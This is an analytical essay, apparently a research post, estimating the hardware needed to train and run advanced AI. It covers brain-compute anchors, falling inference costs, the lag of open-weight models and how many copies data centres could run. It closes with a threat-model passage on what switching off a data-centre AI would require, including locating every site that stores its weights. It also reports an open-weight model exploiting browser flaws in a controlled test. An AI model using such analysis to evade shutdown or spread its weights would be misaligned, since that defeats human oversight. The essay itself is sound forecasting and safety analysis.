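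AI companies' leading models are too big to run on a gaming graphics card. If the first AI smarter than humans comes from the methods used to build these models, its size will depend on how those methods develop, and the brain is a poor guide to that. The brain estimate is better evidence of how far the hardware requirement could eventually fall.

A brain-like method could also greatly reduce the computation needed for training. Raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. Byrnes cites an estimate that the equivalent ratio for language models could be several hundred million. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 20 years of brain activity is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the computation used to train Grok 4. People with very little hardware might therefore be able to train an AI that learned as efficiently as a child.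 Training it on a single card running at human speed would still take 20 years, so they would want a few hundred cards and a way to divide the learning among them.

### From brain estimates to a date

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford that much.

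Studying the brain doesn't yield a single estimate of how much training is necessary, so Cotra used six "biological anchors" and weighted them by plausibility. Epoch AI summarised the anchors in 2022.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, with quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
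| A brain-sized neural network, with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
| What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six anchors were much too low. "Feedback" means how much experience the AI needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it, which ranges from a second to about 30 years. For the first anchor, multiplying 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds gives only 10^24 FLOP. Cotra made the figure thousands of times larger, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

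She then assumed that chips would get cheaper, software more efficient and companies more willing to spend. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2050. In 2022 she moved her median forward to 2040. One of her main reasons was that AI might only need to automate AI research, which could then produce the other capabilities needed.

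The date was too late mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast software efficiency would improve. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast with later data and finds that she was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but expected software efficiency to rise only about 30% a year, when it roughly tripled each year. She had relied on a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She had said that she spent less time on this part than on any other.

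Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the anchor with the largest weight requires 300 billion times as much. Effective compute would reach that level in 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020, and in 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold a year. Alexander reports that a later version of the model gives 2030 when it uses the measured growth rates.

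A tenfold error in the computation required would move the date by only about a year at the faster rate. Crude brain estimates can therefore be good enough to forecast the date, even though the same error in the computation needed to run the AI could mean needing ten gaming computers instead of one. Alexander finds that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with feedback over hours or days hardly changes the forecast.

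Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the method as a way to set limits on when advanced AI will arrive. In 2020, the method showed that advanced AI was likely this century on fairly ordinary assumptions. But it was overconfident about the earliest plausible date, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

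Cotra has since joined METR and now bases her forecasts on time horizons. In January 2026 she predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought it would exceed 100 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

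## How fast the hardware needed for a given ability shrinks

The human brain is evidence that intelligence can run on modest hardware, but the record of recent models is a better guide to how soon engineers will manage it. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk about testing AI, describes how the best available performance costs more to run with each generation, while any fixed level of performance soon gets cheaper. The first AI smarter than humans could therefore need a very large machine, but a few years later an equally able AI could run on a much smaller one.

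### How engineers get the same ability from less hardware

With more and cleaner training text, a small model can match an older large one. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, cost $60 per million tokens when OpenAI opened it to the public in November 2021. Three years later, according to the investment firm a16z, the cheapest model with the same score on a broad exam was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, at six cents. It has 3 billion weights, so it was about 58 times smaller than GPT-3 and 1,000 times cheaper. The remaining 17-fold drop in price must have come from other changes, such as better chips and lower profit margins.

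Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, assume as a rule of thumb that a model's number of weights grows with the square root of its training computation. If the training computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the model can be about 2.4 times smaller each year. Models shrank faster than that from GPT-3 to Llama, at nearly fourfold a year, partly because developers now train small models on much more text than the rule calls for.

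Distillation trains a small model on a large model's output. Ordinary text shows the small model only which word came next. The large model can supply a probability for every word that might have come next, or a complete worked solution, so the small model learns more from each example. The method requires a large model that already has the ability, so it can reduce the hardware needed for an ability but can't produce one that no model has.

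Developers can also store each weight in fewer bits, but rounding too coarsely damages the model. Each weight seems to hold about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge, so going below 4 bits would probably gain little.

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but not memory. Kimi K2.6 does about a thirteenth as much arithmetic per token as the largest Llama 3 model, which uses all of its 405 billion weights, but it has 2.5 times as many weights to store. This design makes each answer cheaper on a busy machine but requires a larger machine to run the model at all.

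Shorter reasoning reduces the time a model spends on each task without changing its size. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's research, reports that reaching a certain score on a mathematics test took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December.

Chips' ability to run models has improved faster than their raw speed, because running a model also depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

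| Change | Memory the model needs | Cost of each task |
|---|---|---|
| Better training of small models | Falls | Falls |
| Distillation | Falls | Falls |
| Fewer bits per weight | Falls up to about fourfold | Falls |
| Using only part of the model per token | Usually rises | Falls if the machine is busy |
| Shorter reasoning | Falls slightly | Falls |
| Better chips | Stays the same | Falls |

Cost can therefore fall much faster than the size of the smallest machine that can run the model at all.

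### How fast the price has fallen

Companies rarely disclose how much hardware an answer takes, so researchers measure prices instead. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold).

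The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after AI first reaches it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

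Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. They calculated the price of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token, then fitted a trend to the models that gave the best scores for the money. They had 138 prices from 93 models for the science exam, but only 21 prices for a test of software repair, too few to show that the price had fallen.

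They also tried to separate technical progress from competition by looking at open-weight models alone. Anyone with the chips can sell access to such a model, so its price should stay close to what it costs to run. They divided the fall in those prices by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to software.

Epoch AI had reported much larger numbers in 2025. It found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

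These results conflict less than they seem to. The 2025 study compared prices per token, and newer models often write more tokens. If the price per token drops to a tenth but a new model writes five times as many tokens, each task costs half as much. The rate of the fall also depends on the age of the ability. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall for the highest scores on the science exam and only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest, much like the slowdown Roodman found. Epoch AI had warned that the fastest falls in its range were all from the most recent year and might not last.

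Zhu (2026) gives the lowest estimate in *The Price of Intelligence*, based on the posted prices of 3,208 models from 86 providers. Adjusted for quality, prices fell only about twofold a year in 2025 and 2026, and the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Zhu tracks the whole market, while Roodman follows the cheapest model at each level. Roodman's method is better for finding the least hardware that will do a job, since nobody has to use an inefficient model. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an analysis of costs per task by the software company CatalystNeuro, gives the highest recent figure, a drop of about 30-fold in the year to August 2026.

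| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given score | About 30-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Posted prices across the market, adjusted for quality | About 2-fold |

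### Why price is an imperfect measure of hardware

The price of using a model covers the cost of the hardware and the seller's profit, and either can change while the model and the machine stay the same. In 2024 and 2025, competition probably made prices fall faster than the amount of hardware needed. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden drop in the price of closed models with middling scores, but not in the price of open-weight models.

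In 2026, the hardware needed for a given ability has probably shrunk faster than prices suggest. Higher gross margins alone would double the price of an identical service. Together with higher chip rents, they would roughly triple it, even on the same chips. A shortage of memory chips also made new hardware more expensive.

AI companies have a gross margin of 70%, so they are not using investors' money to sell tokens for less than they cost to produce. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article had worried about this opposite problem, which would make AI look cheaper than it is. The companies do lose money overall, but mostly because of research and training.

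The average price customers pay is an even worse guide, because customers switch models. Fortune (2026) reports that the price US businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents, according to the spending platform Ramp. Over the last month of that period, the leading models' share of usage dropped from 53% to 45%, so part of the saving came from customers switching to weaker models. Du (2026) finds that the list prices of cheap models halve about every 1.1 years, while those of flagship models show almost no trend.

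The open-weight figures are the best basis for a cautious estimate of how fast the hardware needed shrinks. Multiplying a threefold gain from software by a 1.5-fold gain from chips gives 4.5-fold a year. Multiplying this again by the 1.8-fold gain in how well chips run agents would be wrong, because the 4.5 may already include that gain. If chips were already improving in that way in 2024 and 2025, some of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to software came from the chips, and the total is still about 4.5.

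### From a thousand racks to one

Suppose the first AI that can do some task needs 1,000 racks, which cost about $3.5 billion and draw 120 megawatts. If the cost of the task falls by a factor of r each year, it falls 1,000-fold in ln(1,000) ÷ ln(r) years. The table shows how long the cost takes to fall to that of 100 racks, ten racks or one.

| Yearly fall | Basis | 100 racks' worth | 10 racks' worth | 1 rack's worth |
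|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman's price trend | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 4.5-fold | Software 3, chips 1.5 | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 3-fold | Software alone, on the original chips | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.7-fold | Slowest rate found by Gundlach and colleagues | 4.3 years | 8.7 years | 13 years |

The result is one rack's worth of spending, which would buy a newer and faster rack than any of the first thousand. Someone with only the original racks would benefit only from better software, so they would have to wait 6.3 years.

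The slowdown Roodman found makes little difference here. If the quarterly fall in cost shrinks steadily from 66% to 32% over the first two years and then stays at 32%, the cost drops about 250-fold by then and a total of 1,000-fold after 2.9 years. But the fastest part of that drop may have happened because an early price premium disappeared, which would not reduce the number of chips needed.

Memory could be a tighter limit if the model's weights filled all 1,000 racks. If models kept shrinking fourfold a year, as they did between GPT-3 and Llama, an equally able model would fit in one of the original racks after five years. But no known model is anywhere near that large. A first system that occupied 1,000 racks would more likely be running many copies or reasoning at great length, and the hardware needed for either can shrink as the cost falls.

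### How long before leading abilities reach a gaming card

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It looked at models of up to 40 billion weights and compared them with the leading models on four measures, including the PhD-level science exam and a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

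More recent scores suggest a lag near the top of that range. In February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights and would take up 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, just over half of the card's memory. Epoch AI gives it 144.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model of March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 144.6. That makes the lag 11 months, but given the uncertainty in Qwen's score, it could be anywhere from about three months to 14. Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and compressing the model to fit on a gaming card might lower its score a little.

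A Qwen 3.5 model with 11 times as many weights (397 billion) scored only 1.2 points higher. At the index's pace of 14 points a year, that is about one month of progress.

However, running a good model at home hasn't become cheap. The RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI made its estimate, and it now costs more than twice as much.

### How far open-weight models lag

The best open-weight models are too big for a gaming graphics card, but anyone who can afford an eight-chip server can run a model like Kimi K2.6. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in a similar study in October 2025.

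Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and got a similar answer. On 4 November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, a model that had come out 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out. Raschka compared them only with publicly available models, and AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

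The lag is longer in computer security. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Earlier in the year, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at security when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

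The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, compared with 162 for Fable 5 in June (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index that month, so the two scores may not be exactly comparable. But if leading models are improving at roughly that rate, a four-month lag is a bigger disadvantage than it was a year ago.

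### Whether test scores flatter small models

A small model tuned to well-known tests may do worse at real work than its scores suggest. Epoch AI made this point about its own estimate for gaming cards and said the real lag might be somewhat longer.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in tests of hacking ability that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the leading closed models on narrow tasks and seven months behind on exercises that required many steps. The lag had shortened since AISI's earlier tests, when it was six to ten months.

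Small models also have less room for facts, a disadvantage that better training may not remove. Going by Li's tests of obscure knowledge, a model with 35 billion weights would score about 23 percentage points lower than one with a trillion. The smaller model could look up many of the missing facts, but only if it detected that it needed them.

Flawed tests can distort the price trend even when they rank models correctly. Zhu removed the tests whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly fall in price changed by a factor of 1.6. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article made the related objection that finishing a real job also involves retries and a person to check the result. Those costs probably fall much more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions.

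On the other hand, Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. Although GLM-5.3 needs more hardware than a gaming card, the experiment shows that open-weight models have real abilities as well as good test scores.

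The objection justifies adding months to the lag, and perhaps a year for long, messy jobs on a gaming card. But even with a two-year lag, a gaming card in December 2028 would be able to run a model roughly as capable as today's best.

### Whether the trend must hold for new abilities

The hardware needed for an ability that no model yet has may not shrink at these rates. Researchers have measured the trend only for abilities that AI already had, mostly on tests with clear answers that many companies were competing to pass. An ability that depends on an enormous store of knowledge might keep needing a large model. Some ways of reducing the hardware also run out, since developers can't keep halving the number of bits per weight or the length of an answer. Once the easier reductions are gone, the rate may slow to 1.7-fold a year, the slowest that Gundlach and colleagues report.

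There are also good reasons to expect the hardware needed for a new ability to shrink quickly. The first system to do something usually wastes computing power, because its developers were focused on making it work at all. Roodman and Gundlach and colleagues both found the fastest falls among the newest or highest scores. Once the first system exists, others can learn from its output. If it is better than people at AI research, its owners can also use it to improve its own efficiency. The brain suggests that human-level ability is still far from any physical limit.

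We can fairly safely expect the cost to fall tenfold within a few years of the first such system, because even the slowest rate in the table would produce that fall in 4.3 years. A thousandfold fall within five years is more speculative, because the cost would have to keep falling about fourfold a year for the whole period. Roodman's figures are slightly above that rate after two years, but they include changes in profit as well as in hardware.

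## Whether the first systems smarter than humans would fill a data centre

In his remark about the off switch, LeCun assumes that a powerful AI would run in a data centre. People who expect far more from AI than he does often assume this too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Li and Bye (2026) start from that phrase in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* and estimate how many AI agents the world's chips could run.

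LeCun was referring to a single machine and Amodei to many copies of a system. The claim that such an AI needs a data centre can therefore mean that people need one to create the system, to run a single copy, or to run enough copies to have a significant effect.

### Creating the system

The claim is strongest for training. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's, a run in mid-2028 would take about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI (2026) expects to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, would need about eight months to complete that run, using 8-bit numbers at 40% of top speed. Epoch AI projects that by 2030 the largest models would require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Growth will probably slow before then, but a run a tenth the size of the 2028 one would still occupy a tenth of Hyperion for eight months.

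Companies can spread much of the work over several sites, so the chips don't all have to be in one building. But nobody could do the mid-2028 run in an ordinary office, because a single rack would take about 14,000 years to finish it.

Later developers will need less computation to match the first system. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, then about two years after the first system, 100 racks could train its equal in one year. If it improved threefold a year, the wait would be four and a half years. A learning method as efficient as a child's could shorten the wait further, but nobody knows how to build one.

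Anyone who already has a copy of the weights, a file of a few terabytes, can skip the training and the computing power it needs.

### Running one copy

The leading models of 2026 fit on a few servers or one rack, and even a model with 100 trillion weights would fit on four racks. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. A 72-chip rack does about 180 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as one H100, so Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 8,300 racks. A model would need roughly 200,000 trillion weights to fill them.

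A better argument for the data centre is that the same model can do more with more computation. The first system to outdo human experts might be an ordinary-sized model that reasons for a very long time, makes many attempts at each problem, or runs as a large team of copies. Its owner would then need a lot of hardware to get expert-level work from it, even though a single copy would fit on a rack.

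A model writes one token after another, so reasoning for longer mostly takes more time rather than more hardware. A copy that reasons for three days at 35 tokens a second would write 9 million tokens, using much the same hardware as a copy that reasons for a minute. Beyond a certain point, extra chips can't make a single copy reason faster.

Parallel attempts can use a whole data centre. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The number of attempts needed therefore grows quickly as the problem gets harder and p falls.

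To convert the number of attempts into a number of racks, we need to know how many copies of a leading model one rack can run. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware they consider could support 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a relatively efficient Chinese model. For leading models, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number at 33 to 171 million, so an agent running a leading model needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one running DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rack can run about 3,600 copies of Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token prompts, which are typical for programming agents. If the same ratio applies between leading models and Kimi K2.6, a rack can run 60 to 330 copies of a leading model.

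| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts for an even chance of success | Racks needed to run them all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | Part of one |
| 1% | 69 | Two at most |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | About 20 to 120 |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 | About 2,000 to 12,000 |

Only the last row requires a site like Colossus 2, and even there the attempts don't have to run at the same time. One rack could do an hour of Colossus 2's work in about eleven and a half months. For this kind of work, the data centre makes the system faster without making it more capable, although a system that takes a year to answer may be useless.

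Brute force also requires picking out the successful attempt. A computer can do this for a formal proof or a program with good tests, but a person would have to read through 690,000 business plans. Brute force is therefore most useful in fields where AI is already strongest.

Teams of agents are less wasteful, because the members divide up the job instead of each attempting all of it. Programming agents already hand work to sub-agents, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) includes this delegation in a test of how well different chips serve such agents. But some steps have to wait for others, so adding agents doesn't always make a team faster.

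A rack costs about $106 an hour to buy and power, so 8,300 of them cost around $880,000 an hour, nearly 6,000 times what an employer might pay a strong professional. The million-dollar prize for solving a Millennium problem would pay for 68 minutes of computing. A government or an AI company might spend that much on a few extremely valuable problems, but nobody would do it for ordinary work.

### What record results have taken

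Developers have disclosed only scattered figures for the computation behind their best results. OpenAI has not said how much its model used to disprove a conjecture about the unit distance problem in May 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, the model used ordinary written reasoning with no mathematical software. It laid out the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded. But OpenAI may have tried models on many other problems without success, and the total should include the computation used in those attempts.

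Physical Superintelligence's system found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. Three days is a long time for one chain of reasoning, but the running time alone doesn't show how many agents were working at once.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini model needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath test. One rack running a model like Kimi K2.6 could generate that many in under six minutes.

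Programming work also costs little. In Redwood Research's analysis of METR's data, the median cost for GPT-5 to complete a task that would take a person one to two hours was $1.29. These figures show that AI set several earlier records using a small fraction of a data centre, but they come from older models, and the hardest results of late 2026 may have cost far more.

### Ord's argument that the costs persist

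The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that better AI will be expensive to run. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. In his view, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, so each improvement adds to the cost of every answer.

His low estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning comes from two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. In one, letting the model use 100 times as much computation to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half as large, so a company would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the first gain.

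If companies can't afford that, they will have to rely on longer and longer reasoning. The first AI smarter than humans could then be very expensive to run, and might stay expensive.

In a February 2026 reply to Ord for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that more inference is frequently the cheaper way to improve a result. But he doesn't think the cost persists, because Ord looked at models that were the best available when they came out, and the price of matching such a model falls quickly after its release.

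Denain's main example is FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 used 5 million tokens to reach about the same score that o4-mini had reached in April with 43 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to fivefold in a year. Denain puts the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that an AI could first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 after a year and $500 after two.

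Denain also doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few unlabelled points. In another study, a newer method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one, though at a much smaller scale. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, because it was still a small part of training costs.

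The two arguments are largely about different periods. Ord could be right that the first system to reach a new level will need a great deal of hardware, and Denain that later systems at that level won't. If the first system filled all of Colossus 2, then at Denain's rates the cost of the same work would fall to that of one rack in about four to six years.

That could still be too optimistic. Denain thinks models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well developers train them. Small models that learned from larger ones also tend to be more brittle.

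### How much recent progress came from longer reasoning

In January 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thought more than half of AI's gains during 2025 might have come from using more computation on each question. If so, AI was on course to become more expensive than the people it was meant to replace. By July he had largely withdrawn this, mainly because of Redwood Research's analysis.

Redwood Research compared the cost of an AI doing a task with that of paying a person to do it. For tasks near the limit of what each model could do, the AI cost about 3% as much as a person, and that share did not trend upward as models improved. AI now writes hundreds or thousands of times as much reasoning as it did several years ago, but mostly because people give it bigger jobs, which usually take a person longer too.

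Time horizons also grew nearly as fast when Redwood Research counted a task as a success only if the AI cost at most 1/32 as much as a person. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies have been making progress by using more and more computation per task.

Ord had used METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion, that the hourly cost of the best AI agents was probably rising. The difference comes partly from how he calculated hourly cost, which was to divide the budget a model needed to reach its full time horizon by that horizon. For GPT-5, the budget had to be large enough to pay for successes on tasks of four hours or more, but Ord divided it by a horizon of about 1.6 hours. Redwood Research's method seems better, because it compares each task's cost with that task's own length.

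But a model may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the 3% too low. Redwood Research also found no upward trend when it included failures, but this was one analysis of one set of tasks, most of them in programming, and the result might be different for mathematics research.

The low cost also means that AI could reason for longer in future. Wiblin points out that someone could give an AI 30 times as much computation as usual and still pay no more than for a human worker. The improvement would be a one-off, and often small, because both people and AI gain less from each extra hour on the same problem. At $150 an hour, the human's pay would cover the cost of about 1.4 racks. An AI that needed far more than that could still be the first to outdo human experts, but few people would use it until it became cheaper.

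The first smarter-than-human system might fill a data centre while working on an exceptionally hard problem, but each copy in everyday use is unlikely to need a whole one.

### Running enough copies to matter

The number of copies that some hardware can run follows from a simple formula:

population = available computation ÷ computation per copy

Both quantities have to be in the same unit. For language models, tokens per second work better than FLOP/s, because memory often limits their speed. The table applies the formula to Colossus 2, treating it as 8,300 racks that all run Kimi K2.6. The output per rack comes from Epoch AI's estimates, and each copy writes 35 tokens a second.

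| Length of prompt | Output of one rack | Output of Colossus 2 | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 425,000 tokens per second | 3.5 billion tokens per second | 100 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens per second | 1.1 billion tokens per second | 30 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 11,000 tokens per second | 90 million tokens per second | 2.6 million |

The figure in the first row is about 27 times the output that Epoch AI estimates for all of Google's services. But it is a poor guide to AI workers, because they need much more than 8,000 tokens of context. Quilici and colleagues report that agents with long contexts now account for most of the work that AI companies' chips do for customers.

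The last row is probably too low for such agents, because those in the *AgentX* test can reuse more than 95% of their earlier work. A rack's memory can hold about 2,900 conversations of that length, so the number for Colossus 2 should be between 2.6 million and 24 million.

Leading models need more hardware than Kimi K2.6. If each rack ran 60 to 330 copies of a leading model, Colossus 2 could run between 500,000 and 2.7 million copies.

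### How the published estimates compare

Published estimates differ widely, partly because they cover different amounts of hardware. Li and Bye used forecasts of shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, since this memory limits the production of AI chips. They converted the forecasts into a number of chips and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. Some of the chips could come into use later if data centres are delayed.

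Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, covers only one company and only tasks that AI could already do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a leading company using specialised chips to run superintelligent AI at the end of 2027.

| Estimate | Hardware | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips | About 7 million digital workers |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's computing power | About 1 million, thinking 50 times as fast as a person |
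| Li and Bye, leading models | Chips made possible by memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 | 33 to 171 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same chips | About 1.9 billion |

The two figures for the same chips differ by a factor of 11 or more, so the choice of model matters as much as the number of data centres. The speed of each copy also matters, because the million copies in AI 2027's forecast would do as much thinking each second as 50 million people.

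Another method is to assume that a company will run its new model on the chips that trained it. The 100,000 H100s that could train Grok 4 in 145 days have about as much computing power as 560 new racks, which could run between 34,000 and 180,000 copies of a leading model. The H100s themselves would run fewer copies, because the new racks are better suited to running models.

For a future model, the result of this method depends heavily on how much the computation per copy grows. Suppose the next training run uses 10,000 times as much computation in the same number of days. If each copy also needs 10,000 times as much, the company can run no more copies than before. If each copy needs only 100 times as much, as it would if the number of weights grew with the square root of training computation, the company can run 100 times as many. If better software keeps the computation per copy the same,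 it can run 10,000 times as many. This uncertainty is much larger than the uncertainty about how many chips the company owns.

### How many copies would be enough

An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, 4.2 times as many as someone with a 40-hour job. Li and Bye use this ratio to calculate that their agents are equivalent to 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same ratio can be used to calculate how much hardware it would take to match the working hours of different groups of people.

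| Group to match | Agents running nonstop | Racks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 professional hackers | 12 | Part of one |
| 5,000 AI researchers | 1,200 | 4 to 20 |
| All 100 million US knowledge workers | 24 million | 72,000 to 400,000 |

The last group would need between 9 and 48 sites the size of Colossus 2. The 5,000 researchers would need only a corner of a data centre, and a group of hackers the size of a small company would need much less than a single rack. Whether the system needs a data centre therefore depends on its task, and some of the most worrying uses need the least hardware.

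An agent that works as many hours as a person doesn't necessarily do the same work, and no model matched people's work reliably enough in Epoch AI's November tests. An agent that needs ten attempts to do what a person does in one also needs ten times as much hardware. But agents write much faster than people, and one smarter than any human might be worth many ordinary workers.

Running many copies of an AI may also help less than their number suggests. Epoch AI argued in July that, even with millions of virtual researchers, limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay runaway progress. Such limits would reduce the benefit of a whole data centre more than that of a few racks, because later copies would add less than the first ones.

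Copies also have to compete with customers for chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while capacity to produce them at a fixed model size is growing 3.4-fold. But if each copy could do any remote job, its owner could outbid nearly everyone else for chips. The leading developers use less than half of all AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so there would be plenty to bid for.

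Even replacing all the hours worked by US knowledge workers might not require many data centres for long. If the hardware needed per copy fell 4.5-fold a year, the work would need one site instead of 9 to 48 after about one and a half to two and a half years. That period would start only once a model good enough for the work exists, and the first such model may need more hardware per copy than today's models.

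### What would change these answers

The biggest change would come if copies could no longer share one set of weights. If AI had to learn on the job as people do, each copy might need its own set, adjusted by its experience. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion weights, which is Li's best estimate, a GB300 rack could hold eight such sets at 4 bits per weight. Colossus 2 would then have room for about 66,000 copies instead of millions, and matching 5,000 researchers would take 150 racks. Engineers might avoid most of the extra memory use by storing only the changes for each copy, or by merging what the copies learn into one shared model.

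A discovery that made very long reasoning or very large teams much more effective would also make it more likely that the first systems smarter than humans would fill a data centre. A system with 8,300 racks would then be far more capable than one with a single rack, and its owner would have a strong reason to use them all. The results from METR's tasks show little sign of this so far, but they mostly come from programming jobs that take a person hours or days. Nobody has comparable data for problems that would take a team of experts ten years.

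## What it would take to switch off an AI that runs in data centres

Even an AI that fits on one rack will normally run in a data centre, where somebody can turn off the hardware. To stop the AI this way, someone must first notice that it needs stopping. Its dependence on large hardware makes it easier to find but does little to reveal that it is dangerous. They must also know every site where its weights are running or stored, have authority over those sites, and cut the power or access in time. The people who rely on the AI must accept losing it.

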